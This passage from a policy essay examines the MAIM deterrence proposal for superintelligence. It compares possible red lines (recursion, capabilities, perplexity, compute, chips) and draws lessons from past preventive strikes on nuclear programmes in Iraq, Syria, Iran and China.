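An example with invented numbers shows why slicing works. Suppose a rival's AI dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and launching an attack that reliably prevented it would do the state 30. The attack would be worthwhile if dominance arrived in a single step. But if it arrived in ten equal steps, each would add only 10 units of harm, too little to justify an attack.

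A sensible government would look further ahead than one step. Let r be the chance that letting the first step pass means letting the other nine pass too. Attacking at the first step is worthwhile when:

10 + 90r > 30, or r > 22%

On a smooth scale, leaders can tell themselves that they will respond to the next step, so r seems low. If they do this seven times, only 30 of the harm is still to come, and an attack can no longer prevent enough of it to justify what the attacker would lose. At a line that both sides recognise, r is higher, because a government that lets its rival cross has given up the one obvious place to resist. Schelling thinks enemies respect limits in war for this reason, since if they break one, they may not find another in time. A focal point can therefore make a threat more credible even though the attacker would lose as much as before by carrying it out.

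Abecassis gives several reasons to expect AI to advance in small steps. Models become more useful to AI researchers smoothly. Developers can also get closer to automating research without trying to, since a model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too. They cannot reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they can make it considerably more capable after the main training run, through further training or better software tools. A developer could therefore cross a line without intending to, and a foreign government would find out even later than the developer.

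### An intelligence recursion

The people who proposed MAIM prefer to draw the line at recursion, which can be stated as a discrete threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude today's AI-assisted research, so only fully autonomous research would count. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article describes recursion as an application of AI in which thousands of AIs work for months, and says spies could detect it. Recursion is also closely tied to the dangers that the people who proposed MAIM fear most.

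The difficulty is that a developer can get most of the benefit while staying just short of "fully". Suppose people do a share h of the research at ordinary speed, and AI does the rest almost instantly. The project can then go at most 1/h times as fast as before:

| Share of research that people still do | Maximum speed-up | Time for what used to take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
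| 10% | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 20 times | 18 days |
| 1% | 100 times | 4 days |

In this simple model, the line is not arbitrary, because the human bottleneck disappears only when h reaches zero. But a rival would have good reason to panic long before then, because it would already be falling behind at twenty times the old rate when people still did 5% of the work.

Developments in 2026 have made this line harder to apply. In October 2025 OpenAI aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, it now prefers to speak of a "tandem" between people and machines. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. A tandem may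 well be safer than full automation, but a company that kept one person to approve experiments could deny that it was running a recursion, however little that person did.

Schelling's lecture describes a similar case from the Korean War. The United States refrained from bombing airbases in China on the understanding that Chinese bombers flew from North Korea. Chinese aircraft coming from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The gesture worked because both sides wanted to keep the war out of China. If a person's signature played the same role in AI research, the rule would survive without reducing the danger.

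Legislators may supply a better definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*. A statute would have to define recursion for American courts, and Schelling's remarks on precedent suggest that foreign negotiators might adopt the same definition if they had no better one. Such a definition would have to settle a lot. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, for example, says research could help the world decide whether to slow development as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement, but doesn't say how close is too close.

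Another problem is that satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are working on. The commenter may be right that a recursion lasting months would be detectable, but only by a government with good sources inside the company.

### Dangerous capabilities

States could instead forbid models with particular dangerous capabilities. According to Abecassis, an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. Such a limit is tied more directly to harm than any other kind. But skill at virology is a matter of degree, and a foreign government would need access to the model to test for it. If further training can add the skill, a model that passes the test may exceed the limit a few months later.

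In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a more general measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had proposed perplexity as a way to compare models across companies.

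Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and notes the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower numbers mean better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's post:

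- GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99.
- GPT-4 had about 0.91.
- A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.
- Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Under the proposal, companies would agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a defined milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Such an agreement has a clear advantage over a vague threat because it specifies where to stop and what would allow everyone to continue.

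The number itself is less reliable. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so small differences in measurement would matter. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. The first scores 0.80 per token and the second 0.67, so a limit at 0.70 would stop only the second. Testers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

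It would be harder to stop developers from creeping past the limit. According to Pachocki, step-by-step reasoning can make a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The limit would not measure the progress they made that way.

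Still, Pachocki's proposal might attract agreement simply because someone has made it. Schelling imagines two parachutists who are separated after jumping from a failing plane. If one had happened to say beforehand that he would head for the highest hill, the other would probably go there too, even if he hated climbing. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, despite his criticisms. MAIM's proponents could hope for something similar if the United States announced that recursion was its red line and China proposed no alternative. But the parachutists both want to meet, and a government that still hopes to win the race has less reason to seek agreement.

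### Training compute

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI use training compute as the main limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their draft treaty of November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The 10^24 limit would have ruled out even some models below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

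Nothing special happens to a model at 10^24 FLOP, and other powers of ten are just as round, so without a treaty this would be a weak place to stop. European law places extra duties on developers at 10^25 FLOP, and Californian law does so at 10^26. Negotiators could choose one of these numbers and define it, much as the funders of UNRRA chose 1%. Inspectors with access to the chips could then check compliance reasonably well, since the compute used in a run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work.

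The harder problem is that the same amount of compute produces better models each year. Drawing on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the drafters put the improvement at a factor of three, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would therefore be worth:

3³ × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today

After about 4.2 years, the improvement would reach a factor of 100. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which anyone could carry out without permission, would then match a run at today's absolute limit.

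The rate may have risen since 2024. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, and prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. (METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.) The limit would lose its force much sooner at a higher rate:

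| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after three years, in today's terms | Years until a 10^22 FLOP run matches today's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 2.0 |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

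The draft treaty allows the parties to change the thresholds, so they could lower them every year. But each revision would reopen the argument about where to set them, unless the parties had agreed on a schedule in advance. Eventually the limit would reach ordinary consumer computers. The drafters therefore add a ban on research that would make AI more capable. The numerical limit would mean little without this ban, so the treaty would depend on restricting one of the least visible activities in AI. An idea for a better algorithm is far harder to detect than a large training run.

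### Concentrations of chips

Abecassis recommends setting the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The draft treaty includes such a limit, which would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips supports the limits on compute. If an H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them need roughly two years to complete 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to complete 10^22. A cheat would have to wait a long time or assemble a larger group of chips, which the treaty would also forbid. Better algorithms also weaken this protection. After three years of improvement at the drafters' rate, the same 16 chips could match in about 27 days what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today.

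Inspectors can count chips, so a chip limit is easier to apply than a limit on capability. Compliance is still hard to check from outside. The smallest data centres that satellites reliably find could hold roughly 7,000 H100s, more than 400 times the number the draft allows. Without inspectors, a state could enforce only a much looser limit.

A rule against any unmonitored AI chips would be simpler than a limit of 16, as "no gas" was simpler than "some gas", but it would burden universities and small companies that threaten nobody. Schelling warns that people who must coordinate with little communication may have to accept a solution that is unfair to one side or an unnecessary nuisance to both. Abecassis accepts a drawback of this sort. Stopping at chips or data centres would forestall advanced AI altogether and also delay its benefits.

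The candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Limit | Discrete? | Visible to a rival? | Hard to creep past? | Tied to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence recursion | In words | Only with good sources inside | No: people can keep a nominal role | Closely |
| No dangerous capabilities | No | Only by testing the model | No: skills grow after training | Most closely |
| A floor on perplexity | No, though a treaty could fix a number | Only by testing the model | No: reasoning and reinforcement learning escape it | Partly |
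| A cap on training compute | Only once a treaty fixes a number | With access to the chips | For a few years, unless research stops | Loosely, and less each year |
| A cap on unmonitored chips | Fairly, and a total ban would be clearer | Large sites from orbit, small ones only by inspection | Fairly, if inspectors track every chip | Loosely |

The limits closest to the danger are mostly the hardest for a rival to check. The MAIM proposal starts with recursion, which makes sense if the aim is to sabotage only what is truly threatening. Chips are a better starting point for a treaty because the parties can at least count them. A threat to sabotage unmonitored concentrations of chips would lead to such a treaty more naturally than a threat against recursion, but it would put far more harmless projects at risk.

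### Is ambiguity good enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics demand too much precision. In their view, a threat has to shape what a rival thinks it is risking, and an exact red line is only one way to do this. Besides the example of nuclear threats against cyberattack, they cite the law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people without an exact definition. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. They agree that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague, and they want talks between governments to make the lines clearer over time. If the talks fail, they think an early act of sabotage would itself show that a rival had gone too far.

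In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller gives another argument for ambiguity. An explicit red line may let an opponent safely go almost up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM cannot restrain anyone without a precise threshold. A cautious government that does not know whether its rival will respond at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP may stay below 10^24.

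But the examples are less helpful to MAIM than they look, because a recursion could begin with no visible event. The nuclear threat is vague about borderline cases, but its central case, a cyberattack that takes down the American power grid, is one everybody would notice.

"Reasonable" works in law because courts decide what it means. Their rulings bind both parties, and over time other people learn from past rulings what to expect. The United States and China have no such court for AI. If each country interpreted "reasonable" for itself, it would allow whatever its own developers were doing.

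An ambiguous rule would be even harder to inspect. Suppose a treaty banned "dangerously large" training runs, and one government took this to mean runs above 10^24 FLOP while the other took it to mean 10^25. The training runs for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both violate the treaty on the first reading but not on the second. An inspector could measure each run perfectly and still be unable to report whether its developer had complied. Under a threat alone, this disagreement might have made both sides more careful, but under a treaty it would give each side grounds to accuse the other of cheating.

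This happened under the ABM Treaty, even with a radar too large to hide. The treaty restricted where the two countries could build radars for early warning of a missile attack, but exempted radars for tracking objects in space. In 1983 the United States discovered a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites could see the building, but the rule depended on its purpose, and the Soviet Union said it was for space tracking. The Soviet Union did not admit that the radar broke the treaty until 1989.

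Rules about what AI may be used for would raise this problem constantly. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are so alike. A ban on military AI would leave inspectors arguing about intentions, or demanding access to code and data that no government wants to share. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's armed forces.

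They also think governments can make the distinction clearer. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and keeping space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to carry technical markers that inspectors can check.

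Separating military from civilian AI would not by itself prevent a recursion, because a private company could carry one out on civilian chips. Governments might still apply the same idea to AI research by confining all large-scale automated research to a few designated sites. Any such research found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This line would be much clearer than "fully autonomous", and inspectors could concentrate on finding unauthorised sites. But the two governments would have to agree on the sites first, so they could not use this line to decide when to make the threats that are supposed to bring them to an agreement.

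## What followed past preventive strikes on weapons programmes?

Both sides of the MAIM debate rely on the history of nuclear weapons programmes. In September 2025, three months after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Sceptics of preventive attack usually start with Iraq, which hid its programme after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981.

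Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys countries that bombed nuclear sites or considered it, and finds such attacks relatively rare, so there are few cases to learn from. These attacks also test only part of MAIM, which is supposed to make attacks unnecessary. When a government bombs a reactor, either its threats have failed or it never made any. Two attacks on China that the superpowers considered but never carried out are closer to how MAIM is meant to work.

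### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel had already tried covert action, but Iraq continued with the project. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes how Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in 1979, damaging the reactor's cores. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq.

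The time gained by the raid depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. A bomb needs at least 5 kg. The CIA thought Osirak might produce 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. So Iraq would have needed five years on the CIA's figure and less than eight months on Israel's, provided nobody noticed what it was doing. French technicians were always at the site, and Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one weapon. If France had found out, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

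Reiter concludes that the raid caused no substantial delay. In Reiter's view, the best opposing argument is Jeremy Tamsett's. Tamsett argues that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 because the raid had forced it to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, and enrichment proved harder. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a weapon by then, so they would have had no bomb with either material.

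*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Iraq's nuclear programme certainly grew and became better hidden. Saddam Hussein brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979. By Reiter's figures, the programme expanded from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would confirm that the reactor was gone while the scientists worked elsewhere. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam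 Almost Built His Bomb* recounts that, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a programme "of unexpected size and sophistication".

This is good evidence that an attack can drive a programme into hiding, but weaker evidence that the attack made Iraq want a bomb. Reiter reports that in December 1979, before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, judged that the raid was a significant setback but probably did not change Iraq's long-range ambitions.

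The UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq by 15 votes to none, with the United States voting in favour. *Security Council resolution 487* (1981) calls the attack a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and tells Israel to refrain from threatening such attacks. No agreement followed, and Iraq gave up its programme only after losing the 1991 war, when the Council made disarmament and inspections a condition of the ceasefire.

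### Al Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria had failed to declare. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. This is the strongest of these cases for preventive attack, although the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have stopped the project anyway.

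*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer, offers a hypothesis that fits Syria. Attacks should be most useful against states with little nuclear infrastructure, which may decide that rebuilding costs too much and may struggle to find another supplier. They should be most likely to backfire against states that have already mastered the technology, which can rebuild sooner and whose officials have more invested in carrying on.

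Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, not to retaliate, and few governments protested. But the silence did nothing to start negotiations. Syria cleared the ruins and built over the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and refused further visits. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council took no action.

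Syria had hidden its reactor from the start, so its secrecy was not a response to the attack. It may have learned the need for secrecy from the strike on Osirak. Two years before the raid on Syria, Reiter noted that several states had begun to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities after 1981.

### Stuxnet and the 2015 nuclear deal

Stuxnet is the one prominent precedent for cyberattacks, the preferred form of sabotage under MAIM. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced about a thousand of them. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's programme range from almost no time to about two years. By 2013 Iran had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before the attack.

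In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors. MAIM's defenders would hope for this sequence of sabotage followed by a verified agreement, but much else happened in between. The Security Council tightened sanctions in 2010, and the United States and Europe cut into Iran's oil exports in 2012. Iranians elected a more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013. The United States also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Iran probably valued relief from sanctions far more than relief from malware. An annex to the deal offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, whereas under MAIM states would keep their AI projects exposed to it.

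The Iran deal also shows that negotiators can settle on arbitrary-looking limits if they know how those limits relate to the danger. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, keep 300 kg of it and run 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz. None of these numbers is a focal point in the way that zero enrichment is. But American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, and physicists could calculate which combinations of limits would achieve that. Nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for AI.

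Later sabotage made diplomacy harder. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in April 2021 diplomats met in Vienna to discuss reviving it. Within days, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade. In June, another attack damaged a workshop that made centrifuge parts. Iran then stopped the IAEA from replacing its cameras there for about six months, and Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs might have used the cameras to plan the attack.

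### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon later put it at up to two years.

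One reason for the difference is that nobody outside Iran knows what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stock for a year and a half. Iran had still not let inspectors into any bombed site. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

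Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Israel had prepared its campaign well before the declaration, which therefore did not cause the attack. But a government deciding whether to declare a secret data centre might still be wary because of the timing.

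Iran gives security reasons for keeping inspectors out. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) notes that Iran has also objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear programme. Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports a complaint by Iran's ambassador that blaming Iran for the interruption to inspections confuses the victim with the aggressor. A government hiding a bomb programme would make the same arguments, but Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests that a government without one might make them too.

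The 2025 strikes did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) lists stopping an Iranian bomb among President Trump's main reasons. By June, Iran had fortified the sites holding its uranium and laid mines there, according to CNN reporting relayed in Greek in Καϊσερλίδης's *Αποκάλυψη CNN* (2026).

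That month the war did lead to an initial agreement. Iran promised to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States waived oil sanctions, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls a major concession. They left the rest of the nuclear programme to two more months of talks. By July, American officials thought a nuclear deal was becoming less likely, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in Raw Story's *Trump's team makes rare admission his Iran gamble is unraveling* (2026).

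By November the two countries were in a stalemate. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that Trump had chosen a naval blockade over more bombing because he had come to think that bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on Gulf energy facilities. On 1 December he said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iran threatened to stop its neighbours exporting oil if it could not export its own. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), a repost of CBS News reports, also quotes the UN secretary-general calling the attack on Iran "a clear miscalculation".

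Defenders of the strikes can fairly say that Iran has no known bomb and has lost most of its enrichment capacity. But Iran looks much less promising as a model for reaching a treaty than it did when Hendrycks and Khoja cited it, because the strikes destroyed machinery that inspectors had been monitoring, and inspectors can no longer find the material left behind.

### Why the superpowers left China alone

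President Kennedy worried about China's nuclear programme more than many of his advisers did. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop it or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. American officials then studied air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by forces from Taiwan.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected the United States to remain overwhelmingly superior even if China had a few bombs. He thought an attack might miss important sites, would only delay the programme, and would make the United States look like the aggressor. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested one a month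 later.

The Americans had also misunderstood the weapons programme they were considering bombing. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had thought was not yet ready. They could have destroyed the reactor that looked crucial without preventing the test. This is a precedent for Arnold's worry about judging a rival's AI progress from outside, and the Americans made the mistake even though their aircraft and satellites had photographed the programme's large buildings.

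The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought along the border. In August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made clear that it did not want one. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet commanders could not be sure of destroying every weapon. An attack also risked a long war with a country of about 800 million people. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were planning an attack or bluffing.

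The threat seems to have succeeded in starting talks. China had been resisting negotiations over the border, but in September its premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and talks began in October. This is the best historical evidence MAIM's defenders have that threats can bring a nuclear-armed rival to negotiate. However, the talks were about the border, and they did not resolve the dispute for many years. China carried out two more nuclear tests that September. Fear of the Soviet Union also pushed China towards the United States, which Moscow is unlikely to have wanted.

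China hid and hardened parts of its nuclear programme even though nobody attacked it. From 1964 it moved strategic industries into remote inland areas, and in 1967 it began digging a plutonium plant into a mountain near Fuling. The plant was still unfinished when China cancelled it in 1984, which supports the MAIM argument that hardening is slow and expensive.

American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb because they expected their own arsenal to deter China from using it. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might neutralise a nuclear arsenal. A government that believed them would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy or Johnson had, but it would face the same risks of retaliation and of hitting the wrong sites.

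### How the cases compare

"The reply" in the last column is the claim that threats are the only realistic first step towards an agreement.

| Case | Delay | Reaction | Did the programme go underground? | Agreement afterwards? | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak: Israel, 1981 | Disputed | Unanimous condemnation | Yes | No, only disarmament after defeat in 1991 | Supports the concealment objection; weakens the claim that attacks gain legitimacy |
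| Al Kibar: Israel, 2007 | Apparently permanent, with help from a civil war | Near silence | It was already secret | No | Weakens the concealment objection; gives the reply no support |
| Stuxnet: probably the US and Israel, 2009–10 | Up to about two years | Little formal protest | Iran was already building a plant in a mountain | Yes, in 2015, after sanctions and concessions | Gives the reply some support; weakens the objection that limits cannot settle |
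| Iran: Israel and the US, 2025 | Months to two years | Divided, with no Security Council condemnation | Uranium is missing and inspectors are shut out | An interim deal in 2026, then stalemate | Supports the concealment and legitimacy objections |
| China: considered by the US, 1963–64 | None | None, as the plans were secret | Partly | Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which China joined in 1992 | Weakens the reply |
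| China: considered by the Soviet Union, 1969 | None | American disapproval | Partly | Border talks only | Gives the reply some support; supports the concealment objection |

The third column seems to show preventive attack becoming more acceptable. The United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981, kept quiet in 2007 and joined the bombing in 2025. But the targets also differed. Iraq had declared its reactor and accepted inspections, while Syria had kept its reactor secret. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Perhaps governments more readily tolerate an attack on a state that has broken a promise. Three attacks are too few to distinguish this explanation from a general weakening of the norm, or from the effect of the United States' veto.

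### From enrichment plants to data centres

In every case where a government attacked, the target was much weaker than the attacker or its main ally. Syria could do little to Israel, and in 1981 Iraq was already fighting Iran. When the target was China, both superpowers held back. The United States and China resemble that case more than the others, so the record gives us more reason to doubt that either would carry out a serious attack than it gives us evidence of what would happen if one did. Both countries have also mastered AI development, and according to Braut-Hegghammer's brief, attacks on states with that kind of mastery are likely to backfire. That remains a hypothesis based on a handful of nuclear programmes.

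It is also difficult to tell how much a threat contributed when sanctions and diplomacy ran alongside it. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Four months later North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Either the threat of bombing or the offer could explain the agreement, so the case does not settle the disagreement between people who favour threats and those who favour engagement, as Braut-Hegghammer's brief does. A threat that worked before a programme became public might not appear in the record at all.

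Data centres differ from enrichment plants in ways that both help and hurt MAIM. Iran's missing uranium will be usable for thousands of years, whereas AI chips soon become outdated, and nobody could move a large data centre's worth of them unnoticed overnight. Bombing a data centre might therefore leave less that could be used to rebuild the programme. But trained models are easy to copy and hide. At two bytes for each parameter (the numbers that a model learns in training), a model with a trillion parameters is a two-terabyte file that fits on a single drive. Its developer could keep copies anywhere and run them on whatever chips survived. Inspectors know roughly how many kilograms of Iran's uranium are missing, but they may not know how many copies of a model to look for.

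AI development also moves faster than nuclear programmes, so a short delay matters more, but there is less time for diplomacy. After Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013, negotiators took another 20 months to reach the final one. A six-month delay from sabotaging an AI project would end long before a negotiation of that length produced a treaty.

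## Is threat-based stability the only realistic first step?

MAIM's defenders can concede that sabotage gains little time and that diplomacy is slow, and still argue that only the threat of sabotage would bring a hostile rival to negotiate. This argument could succeed even if the threats are dangerous, as long as every other first step is worse or impossible.

### The defenders' case

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, because that is their job. Many American security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence, and Chinese analysts presumably know them just as well. On this view, plans for sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends them, and all a doctrine can do is make their use more predictable. Without one, a country with a weak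 AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Proponents also argue that rivals will not simply agree to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a wary government would want to be able to stop a violation as well as detect it.

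Finally, fear of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to build the verification they lack. Without one, states will not rush to set up inspections, because inspections are intrusive. A state under threat may accept them to reassure its rival or because it has to give in to pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "organic pathway" to cooperation.

This is a good argument against asking rivals to trust each other's promises. But a voluntary moratorium is the weakest alternative to MAIM, and a treaty with inspectors and penalties would answer most of the same objections. The defenders show that an agreement needs some penalty for cheating, but they have not shown that the penalty must be sabotage or that the threat of it must come before the agreement.

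### Better than racing

MAIM looks more attractive if the alternative is an unrestrained race. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that both deterrence and cooperation are better than racing.

They argue that a race is bad even for the likely winner, who might lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race. In July 2025 they thought no real race between governments had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. If a government raced because it thought its rival would inevitably do so, it could therefore cause the race it feared.

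Deterrence might prevent this and give researchers and diplomats more time. Cooperation would help them make more progress in that time, so deterrence and cooperation could each make the other more valuable. This is probably the most persuasive argument for starting with threats, because it treats them as temporary and gives them a limited purpose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not recommend deterrence. They call cooperation "robustly promising" and say that whether to pursue deterrence "remains uncertain". Too much hostility could undermine most cooperation. A long standoff might also encourage governments to build AI systems that seek power, because each would want systems able to prevail over its adversary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference a standoff would make, since governments would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. Their argument supports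 choosing deterrence over a race, but it does not show that deterrence is a better first step than negotiation.

### How can a government aim the threat?

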